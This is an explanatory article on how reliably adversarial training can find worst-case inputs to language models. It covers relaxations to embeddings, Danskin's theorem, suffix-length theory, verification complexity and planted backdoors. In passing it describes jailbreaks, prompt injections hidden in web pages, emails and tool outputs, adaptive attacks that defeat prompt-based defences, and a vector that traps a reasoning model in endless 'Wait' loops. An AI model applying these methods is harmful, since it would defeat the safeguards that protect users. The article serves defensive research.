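# How reliably worst-case inputs to language models can be found for adversarial training

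## What a worst-case input is and how training uses it

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs chosen to make its current version fail, in order to make it more reliable. It began in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier name the wrong object. Developers now also use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. The failures that matter there include giving weapon-making instructions that the developer trained the model to refuse, and obeying a command that a stranger has hidden in a web page. In both fields, each round of training requires a search for an input on which the model does badly, ideally the one on which it does worst. For language models, nobody has an efficient way to find this worst-case input exactly.

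Worst-case inputs to language models are hard to find because text is made of discrete units. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes the embeddings through many layers of computation. The numbers passed between layers are called hidden activations, and the model uses the last of them to compute a probability for every possible next token. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so an algorithm can adjust them by any amount, but it can change a token only by replacing it with another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of only 20 tokens.

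### The inner and outer loops

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each example consists of an input x and its correct answer y, and E is the average over examples. The loss L grows as the model's output gets worse. A change to the input is written δ, and the perturbation set S contains all the changes the search may consider. The inner maximisation searches S for the change that gives the highest loss with the current parameters. The outer minimisation then adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

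Suppose a classifier has two weights, 2 and −1, and answers "positive" whenever the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.5), whose correct class is "positive", the sum is 0.5, so the answer is right. An attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.25. The inner loop searches for the most damaging move, which lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, giving (0.25, 0.75) and a sum of −0.25, so the answer is now wrong. The outer loop then takes an ordinary training step on the moved input instead of the original. With the standard logistic loss and a step size of 1, the weights become roughly 2.14 and −0.58. The original input now gives a sum of 0.78, and the worst permitted move lowers it only to 0.10, which is still positive. Because the weights have changed, the search has to be run again for the next training step.

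*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that the inner loop can be solved exactly for logistic regression, because the worst-case change to the input follows from the signs of the weights. It then used the same idea as a fast approximation for deep networks, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moving every pixel a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. Earlier work had needed a slow optimisation for each example, which made large-scale training impractical. On handwritten digits, a network trained without the method misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way, and a network trained with it misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so most of the gain came from searching for bad inputs. The 17.9%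 figure measures resistance only to the one-step attack used in training.

Mądry and colleagues replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the image back inside the permitted set after each one. To test whether this search came near the true maximum, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that isolated, much higher peaks might exist. These results are the empirical evidence for trusting an approximate inner loop, and they cover only small changes to pixels.

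### What changes when the input is text

With text, a gradient still shows how to adjust an embedding slightly, but the resulting vector usually doesn't match any token. The attacker can also change the input much more freely. Image researchers limited S to small changes because larger ones can change the correct label, as replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog does. A language model shouldn't give bomb-making instructions whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious limit to put on the prompt. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on attacks against language models is making no progress, and gives this as one reason why the problem is harder to define and measure than it was for images. The paper also reports the opposite view, that forbidding an output should be easier than preserving the right label everywhere. It replies that an attacker can split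 a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard even to check whether a model has avoided the forbidden output.

The loss also changes, and *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version. The inner loop searches for the change to a harmful request that makes a particular harmful reply most probable. The outer loop then trains the model to make a safe reply to the changed request more probable and the harmful reply less probable. Developers often add a third term that rewards good answers to ordinary questions, because a model can otherwise achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

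The inner loop can search over tokens, embeddings or hidden activations. A token-space attack might append a fixed number of tokens to the request and try to pick the worst ones. An embedding attack keeps the number of tokens fixed and shifts each embedding by up to a set distance, which takes far less compute to repeat throughout training. A latent attack shifts the hidden activations instead. Another language model can also do the searching. For *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each valid failure it caused, while a group of defending models earned rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate training inputs for GPT‑5.6.

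### Who controls which part of the input

The right perturbation set depends on what an attacker can change. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the model's developer trained it to refuse. The set therefore includes almost everything a person can type, over several turns if the product allows a conversation.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who controls something the model reads on the user's behalf. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. The user's request stays fixed, and the attacker chooses the text in one part of the input. For each training scenario, OpenAI specified where that text appeared (part of a file, a web-page banner, the body of an email, or the output of a tool) and what counted as a successful attack.

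To plant a trigger, or backdoor, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself so that a chosen word or phrase later sets off the bad behaviour. The attacker already knows the phrase, but a defender has to search for it among all possible strings, and near misses may produce no sign that it exists.

Attackers also differ in what they know. White-box attackers have full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who receive the model's probabilities from those who receive only its text. Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box. A developer running adversarial training has white-box access to its own model, which is an advantage over most outsiders, although attacks found on an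 openly available model sometimes work on a closed one.

A static attack is fixed in advance, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the specific model and its defence. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection that rely on wording. One marks off the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks from a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

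### Lower bounds, upper bounds and success rates

Those two figures do not conflict, because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If an attack finds an input with a loss of 5, the worst loss is at least 5. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that any attack gives a valid lower bound, so measured risk tends to understate the true risk. They re-tested an image defence that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation, and a stronger search reduced that to 0% by exposing a vulnerability the original evaluation had missed.

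When an attack fails, either the model is robust or the attack is too weak, and the failure alone doesn't show which. To distinguish the two, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), first used brute force to find a successful input, then ran the attack over the same search space. If the attack failed to find one, it was too weak, because the space was known to contain a successful input.

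An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no input in a stated set causes a failure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the true worst case as lying between the lower bound from attacks and the upper bound from certificates. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, and useful certificates are difficult to obtain for models this large.

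Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. A test case is normally a harmful request, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each. ASR@k counts a test case as a success if any of k attempts works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is 98% when p = 1% and k = 392. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses 392 because of a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 sampled replies per request and another scored 31% with one. A large k is more relevant to worst-case questions, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success, but rates with different k can't be used to rank attacks. OpenAI reports a different measure, the average success over all attempts.

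An ASR also depends on how accurately a person or program judges which replies are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true failure rate of 50%. An automatic judge that is 80% accurate on both would measure 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's replies. False alarms by the judge can invalidate even the lower bound, which holds only if the recorded successes are real.

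### Four ways to miss the worst case

A training input can fall short of the true worst case for four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

When the algorithm searches a continuous set instead of real token sequences, the relaxation gap is the worst loss over that set minus the worst loss over real text. Search error is the worst loss in whichever set the algorithm searches minus the loss it finds. Uesato and colleagues called this difference, averaged over the data, a model's "obscurity" to the attack. The relaxation gap and search error can offset each other. Suppose the worst real text gives a loss of 4, the worst embedding change gives 7, and the algorithm finds 5. The relaxation gap is 3 and the search error is 2, so training uses a loss of 5, which is higher than any text could cause, possibly for reasons unrelated to text. The relaxation gap can also be negative. A small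 ball around the embeddings of a ten-token request contains no thirty-token prompts, so some real attacks may be worse than anything inside it.

Objective error is a mismatch between the loss and the harm. Many attacks maximise the probability that the reply opens with a fixed phrase of agreement, because that is easy to compute. But a model can open with the phrase and then say nothing useful, or give dangerous help without it, so even a perfect search would find the wrong inputs. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier analysis of image classifiers, likewise traced part of the error to a substitute loss and part to a permitted set that was too small.

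Coverage error concerns the requests from which the search begins. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) describe models that resist elaborate optimised strings but comply when a request is translated or put in the past tense. They attribute this to small, fixed training sets, which contain too few kinds of request even though the inner loop searches around each one. Whether such a failure counts as coverage error depends partly on how the perturbation set is defined. If the set included every paraphrase and translation, the same failure would be a search error, though in practice no inner loop searches that widely.

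### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can prove that some of these errors must exist, or limit their size, under assumptions that real models may not meet. When researchers compare attacks on the same model, a stronger attack reveals search error in a weaker one, but they still don't know how far the best attack is from the true maximum. Known-answer tests can show a miss directly, but only in cases small or artificial enough for someone to know the answer. Training experiments are closer to the practical question because they test whether training against an approximation makes real text attacks succeed less often, though only for the attacks that the experimenters tried. Outside researchers, who design attacks after seeing the defence, often find what the original tests missed, but when they fail, the result is still only a lower bound. Deployed models show how well the method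 works at full scale, but companies usually combine it with other changes and publish only some measurements, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the search.

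## Theory of replacing tokens with continuous inputs

An embedding attack searches over vectors instead of token sequences, which is easier. Mathematicians call this kind of substitution a relaxation. How the result compares with the worst real text depends on which vectors the attack may use and how thoroughly it searches them.

### Three relaxed sets

Suppose a request has n tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. The real inputs of that length form a finite set of Vⁿ points in embedding space. The usual embedding attack shifts each embedding by at most a distance ε, so it searches a small ball around each token. The convex hull is a larger set that contains every weighted average of token embeddings, such as 70% of one token and 30% of another. The largest set allows any vector.

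Write T for the token sequences, R for the relaxed set and L for the loss. If R contains every member of T, then

max over T of L ≤ max over R of L

because extra options cannot lower a maximum. Training that pushed the relaxed maximum below some level would therefore push the loss on every token sequence below it too. The hull and the unrestricted set contain every sequence of n tokens, though no longer ones.

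A small ball around a token's embedding usually contains no other token. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained models with a radius of 0.05. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, put the standard deviation of the numbers in one model's embedding layer at about 0.02. That model uses 4,096 numbers per token. A rough estimate that treats these numbers as independent puts two tokens typically about 1.8 apart, which is 36 times the radius.

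Even if the relaxed set contains every real text, that alone does not give a usable bound, because a search that stops short of the relaxed maximum may return a loss below that of the worst real text. A continuous loss has a maximum over the ball and over the hull, but over unrestricted vectors it may keep rising as the vectors grow and never reach one.

If the loss were a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the embeddings, its maximum over the hull would equal its maximum over token sequences, because a convex function reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull and every corner is a token sequence. A neural network's loss is not convex, so its maximum can lie between tokens, at embeddings that no text produces.

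### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose the embedding space has one dimension and the request has one token. The vocabulary has four tokens, at −2, 0, 1 and 3, with harm scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. The current token is at 0. Between tokens the score varies continuously, with a peak of 0.9 at 0.4 and a dip to 0.05 at −1.

A ball of radius 0.5 around the current token covers everything from −0.5 to 0.5. Gradient ascent from 0 finds the peak of 0.9 at 0.4. This is the true maximum within the ball, so the search error is zero. The nearest token to 0.4 is at 0, so rounding returns the harmless token where the search started. The worst token, at −2, lies outside the ball. The relaxation gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, which a developer who knew only that figure might mistake for a safety margin.

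Suppose training only flattens the peak, so that the score rises in a straight line from 0.1 at token 0 to 0.2 at token 1. The worst score in the ball falls from 0.9 to 0.15, but token −2 still scores 0.7, so the relaxation gap is now −0.55. In a real network the same parameters affect every input, so flattening one peak might also lower the score at token −2. Developers who train on embedding attacks rely on such side effects, and only experiments can show how large they are.

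The convex hull runs from −2 to 3 and contains all four tokens, so if training brought the maximum over the whole hull below 0.2, every token would score below 0.2. But gradient ascent from 0 cannot verify that the maximum is that low. After the flattening, it climbs gently to the right and stops at token 3, so the highest score it finds is 0.3. The dip at −1 keeps it from reaching the score of 0.7 on the other side.

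Restarting from random points would solve the problem here, since any start to the left of −1, a fifth of the hull, leads to token −2. But if a prompt had twenty positions like this one, and a high loss required all twenty to end up on the left, a random start would succeed only about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. Unrestricted vectors have the same problem, and they also allow values below −2 and above 3, which correspond to no token or mixture of tokens.

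### Rounding vectors back to tokens

An attacker who can only type text has to turn the vectors back into tokens. The simplest method, projection, replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest. In the example, projection lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues measured a failure of this kind in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tried to stop a model from ever finishing by placing one extra vector before the user's question. They optimised the vector, with no limit on its size, to make hesitant words such as "Wait" more probable after each punctuation mark that ends a step. In a first test on 50 school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model called R1-Llama ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens every time with the vector and 2% of the time without it.

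When the researchers replaced the vector with its nearest token, the attack loss typically returned to its level before optimisation. They attributed this to the nearest token being further away than the small shifts the vector could tolerate. To test this, they trained two successful vectors separately and evaluated points on the straight line between them. The attack kept working near each end, so small shifts did little damage. When they replaced each point with its nearest token, the attack failed everywhere on the line, including at both ends.

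They then tried to make the vector survive rounding. They added random noise during optimisation, which should have made the vector tolerate larger changes. The optimisation converged even with noise ten times the standard deviation of the model's embedding values, but the rounded vector still failed. This may be because random noise rarely points towards a token, whereas rounding always does. Projecting every 300 steps and then resuming did not help either, because the loss jumped after each projection and the jumps did not shrink. Using other measures of distance, compressing the embeddings to fewer dimensions first, and using ten vectors instead of one also failed. The researchers eventually wrote the vector into the model as the embedding of a trigger token, which requires tampering with the model.

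These tests cover one kind of attack, mostly on one model. They show that the nearest token is a bad choice but leave open whether another token would work. Scoring every token in the vocabulary would find the best single-token prefix and measure the relaxation gap exactly for that case. Some token-space optimisers also convert continuous inputs back to tokens more carefully than by rounding once at the end.

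Adversarial training can use the vectors directly, without rounding them to tokens. Embedding attacks can therefore still be useful for training when projection fails, but some of that training may go toward inputs that no user can send.

### Danskin's theorem and the training step

Once the search has returned an input, the outer loop computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters on that input alone. It treats the input as fixed, although changing the parameters can change which input is worst. A theorem from 1966, named after the mathematician John Danskin, gives conditions under which this shortcut is correct. Write the worst-case loss on one example as

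f(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

and let S*(θ) be the set of changes δ that attain the maximum. The theorem requires S to be compact, which for sets of vectors means closed and bounded. It also requires L to be continuous, and its gradient with respect to θ to exist and vary continuously. Then, if the parameters move in a direction γ, the rate at which f changes is

max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨γ, ∇L(θ, x + δ, y)⟩

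where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ and the angle brackets denote the dot product. If only one δ attains the maximum, the gradient of f is simply the gradient of L at that δ, and the shortcut is exact. A finite set of token sequences is also compact, so the theorem would cover an exact search over tokens equally well. The relaxation makes the search easier and isn't needed for the training step.

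The guarantee weakens when several inputs tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues had concluded from the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser reduces the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this corollary with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher, one of those researchers, gives a very short counterexample in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ ties. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1, so training lowers θ to, say, −0.1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

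In that case θ = 0 was already the best value, but the same thing can happen when the worst-case loss can still be reduced. Suppose two prompts tie for the worst loss, and their gradients with respect to two parameters are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A gradient descent step of size 0.1 on the first prompt changes the parameters by (−0.2, −0.1). This lowers the first prompt's loss by 0.5 but raises the second's by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Averaging the gradients with weights of one third and two thirds gives (0, 1), and a step of the same size against that average lowers both losses by 0.1.

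Latorre and colleagues based their remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, on this idea. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for text models that collects several adversarial examples for each input and looks for the combination of their gradients that best approximates the steepest descent. Weighted averages are the right combinations to search because, when the loss is convex in the parameters, the valid slopes of the worst-case loss at a tie are exactly the weighted averages of the tied gradients, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states.

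Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem at any practical step size. If the second prompt in the example had started 0.05 below the first, the step would still have left it 0.05 above the old maximum. Cevher reports that, on images, searches from different starting points ended at clearly different perturbations with similar, high losses.

When the search misses the maximum, the theorem no longer applies. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the analysis to networks whose loss has kinks, and finds that a valid direction still requires at least one optimal inner solution. A suboptimal solution can give a direction of zero, which stalls training. Mądry and colleagues offered a weaker assurance, that a step on any genuine adversarial example at least reduces the loss on that example. In the four-token example, training at 0.4 would lower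 the score at 0.4, but the gradient that matters for real text is the one at −2, which the search never reaches.

In practice, adversarial training has worked better than these results might suggest. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply to an inexact search, but finds good robustness against the perturbation set used in training. Latorre and colleagues found that their method made faster early progress than projected gradient descent on small colour images and was more stable. Projected gradient descent still did better with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, two standard components of image networks, and they wrote that current theory cannot explain why.

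### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Danskin's theorem takes the loss as given, but Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual loss is the wrong one for the attacker to maximise. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its error has no useful gradient. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by minimising it. But raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the error, so an attacker can increase the cross-entropy without causing a mistake.

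In their example, a classifier chooses among ten classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class at 11%, one other class at 9% and the rest at 10% each, so the classifier is still right, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so the classifier is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and miss the one that causes a misclassification.

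Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the margin instead, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. The attacker searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the input with the largest margin. If the true maximum is positive, the input that reaches it causes a mistake, and if it is zero or less, they show that no permitted input does. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the input the attacker finds. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the two players optimise different quantities.

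On small colour images, the change mainly helped late in training. With the standard method, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 45.9% at the best checkpoint to 39.5% at the last, a decline known as robust overfitting. With the new method, it fell only from 45.2% to 45.0%. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, so the benefit was that training did not have to be stopped at the right moment. The equivalence also depends on finding the true maximum of the margin, which gradient ascent on a deep network cannot guarantee.

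Adversarial training of language models already gives the attacker and defender different objectives, since the attacker aims for one particular harmful reply and the defender for a safe one. But this split has no guarantee like Robey and colleagues', because there is no short list of harmful replies to search one at a time. An attacker can fail to make the chosen reply likely while another harmful reply becomes easy to obtain. This objective error would remain even with a perfect search over any of the three relaxed sets.

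### Short training suffixes and longer attacks

Every relaxation described so far fixes the number of positions, but a user can type a longer prompt than any used in training. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how well training against attacks of one length protects against attacks of another. They considered attacks that add a suffix of extra tokens after the request, and proved their result for a much simpler model than a chatbot.

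The simple model is a transformer with one layer of linear attention. Its prompt consists of N examples of a linear regression problem, each a vector x with its label y, followed by a new x whose label the model must predict. Each prompt uses a different randomly drawn rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. The attacker appends M more examples and shifts each of their x vectors by up to ε to make the squared error of the prediction as large as possible.

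Fu and colleagues justify the comparison by representing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1. Any two different tokens are then √2 apart, so a ball of that radius around one token contains all the others. This ball is a much looser relaxation than one of radius 0.05 around a learned embedding.

To get an exact solution, they replaced the inner maximisation with an upper bound that they could write as a formula. They also assumed normally distributed data, a particular symmetric starting point with small weights, and training by infinitely small steps for an infinite time. With d the number of entries in x, two further assumptions make the result readable: suffixes at most of the same order as N, and ε of order √d. If the training suffix has M_train examples and the attack has M_test, the worst-case error of the trained model is then at most

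O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where O() hides constant factors. The suffix lengths enter through a quantity that grows roughly as the square of the length. In the full bound the test version of this quantity appears once in the numerator, and the training version appears squared in the denominator, which is why the powers are 2 and 4. The last term depends on the ratio √M_test / M_train, so doubling the training length allows an attack four times as long without raising the bound. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length around √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length around M.

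"Enough" here refers to how the bound grows. With N = 100, an attack of length 100 and a training suffix of length 10, the expression inside the last term equals 10,000. If the training suffix also has length 100, it equals 1. Both figures come from an upper bound, so the actual errors may be far lower, but the theorem does not show that training on short suffixes protects as well as training on long ones.

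The researchers also trained five language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against suffixes found by GCG, a gradient-guided token search. Training suffixes ranged from 5 to 50 tokens (M_train) and attack suffixes from 5 to 120 (M_test). When GCG also generated the test attacks, their success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

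A correlation of this kind supports the theory's direction more than its square root, because any ratio that increases with the attack length and decreases with the training length would probably correlate with success too. The pattern also didn't hold for other attacks. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.76 with GCG but zero with GCQ, another token search. The theory is about suffix length, so it barely applies to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the whole request instead of adding a suffix. Training cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 84% to between 42% and 55%, but longer training suffixes gave no steady improvement.

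### Embedding perturbations and singular values

Fu and Wang asked why training on shifted embeddings should protect against changes to the tokens themselves. They added an embedding matrix W to the same kind of linear transformer, so that each example x becomes Wx before it reaches the attention layer. During training, the attacker shifts all N embedded examples by up to ε each. At test time, the attacker shifts the last M examples by up to ρ each before they are embedded.

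Their bound depends on the singular values of W, written σ₁ to σ_d, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. They again trained on a formula that bounds the true loss from above and made the same assumptions about the starting point and the training process. They also required the embedding to have no more dimensions than the original input. The worst-case error is then at most

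O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. For a given W, a larger training radius ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Fu and Wang present this as the explanation of why embedding attacks help against attacks on real inputs.

A shift of length ρ in the original input becomes a shift of at most σ_max·ρ after embedding, where σ_max is the largest singular value. If ε is at least σ_max·ρ, the ball used in training contains every attack the test allows, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the real one. With a smaller ε, the ball may exclude some attacks, as the ball around token 0 excluded token −2. The theorem still gives a finite but weaker bound in that case.

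The bound is also better when the singular values are close to each other. For example, with ε = 1 and two singular values both equal to 1, the fraction is 2/2 = 1. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same average, it is about 13. But W is learned in training and changes with ε, and the theorem does not solve for it. If training with a larger ε produced a W with larger or more uneven singular values, some or all of the benefit could disappear.

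Unlike the model in this theory, real language models have many layers of nonlinear attention. Their attackers also want particular harmful text, whereas the attacker in the theory only wants the model to output an inaccurate number. The theory lets the attacker make any change within a continuous ball, so it has no step that corresponds to rounding a vector back to a token. Both proofs also replace the inner search with a formula, so they cannot show what happens when gradient ascent stops at a local maximum that isn't the worst case.

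### A test of the singular-value theory on real models

Fu and Wang turned the preference for similar singular values into a training method, ER-CAT. It starts from continuous adversarial training, or CAT, which trains a model on embedding attacks, and adds a penalty on the spread of the singular values of the model's embedding matrix:

loss = CAT loss + β · [ (σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)² ]

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compared the two methods on six models. The table gives GCG's success rate, averaged over five attempts per prompt, and a win rate, which is how often a judging model chose the trained model's answers over an older reference model's.

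| Model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Fu and Wang interpret these results as a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness. With ER-CAT, Vicuna and Mistral gave much better answers but were somewhat less robust, while Llama-2 and Qwen blocked more attacks but gave slightly worse answers. Llama-3.1 fits this interpretation less well, since its win rate fell by 16 points while GCG's success rate fell by one point and that of BEAST, another token search, rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

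The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial part of the loss differently, at 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight trains the model less strongly to refuse, which could by itself produce better answers and weaker defences, the pattern seen on Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither robustness nor answer quality followed a clear trend. They suggest that their optimiser cancels much of the change by rescaling gradients.

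Later work has not settled the matter. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, cite both linear-transformer analyses, but their method leaves the embedding search unchanged and gives more weight to the training examples with the highest losses. They compare it with CAT and two other earlier methods, but not with ER-CAT. Running ER-CAT with and without the penalty, at the same adversarial weight, would show whether the singular values make the difference.

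## Theory of inputs that cannot be found and bounds that can be proved

In the four-token example, gradient ascent missed the worst token because it started on the wrong side of a dip. Complexity theory and cryptography raise the more serious possibility that a harmful input exists but no efficient algorithm can find it. Certificates avoid the search by proving that a stated set of inputs contains no harmful ones, but for text these sets are small.

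### Verifying a network is NP-complete

A problem belongs to the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and an efficient algorithm for any one of them would solve them all. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The P versus NP question, which remains open, is whether an efficient algorithm exists for NP-complete problems.

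Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, x), is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether any input that satisfies one set of linear conditions produces an output that satisfies another. If the output conditions describe a failure, the answer is "yes" when a failing input exists.

Their proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or their negations, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause has at least one true entry. The network represents true as 1, false as 0 and the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

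y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if any entry is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds up the results. The total equals the number of clauses only if the input satisfies them all, so an algorithm that could always tell whether the network can reach that total would also solve 3-SAT.

Katz and colleagues also tried to extend the proof to inputs anywhere between 0 and 1, but the component they added is faulty because it accepts 0.5 as well as values near 0 and 1. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) = 0 fixes this, since within that range the equation holds only at 0 and 1. Tokens are already discrete, so a search over text doesn't need this step.

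The theorem implies that no algorithm can efficiently verify every ReLU network unless P = NP. It doesn't show that a particular trained model is hard to verify, because the networks in its proof encode logic puzzles, and training may never produce such networks. Katz and colleagues verified 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking every combination of active and inactive units in one network would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Their algorithm could ignore many of the units, and it proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. These networks are far smaller than a language model, so the result doesn't show that language models are easy to verify. A model with many failing inputs may also be easy to attack, even if nobody could prove that a repaired version has none.

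### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not establish how slow the best algorithm must be, so researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Combined with the translation of 3-SAT into networks, ETH implied that verifying some ReLU networks takes time exponential in the number of inputs.

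OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the new running time for a formula with n variables and m clauses as

(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so no constant c works, and the exponential lower bound for network verification is no longer supported. The NP-completeness proof is still valid because it doesn't use ETH. Three weeks before the refutation, OpenAI had released 722 other mathematical manuscripts, and Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

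The refutation does not make verification faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer can store. Translating a network into a 3-SAT formula can also add many variables, which could cancel the speedup even at enormous sizes.

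### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A dishonest developer can build a model whose failing inputs are hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor digits in it.

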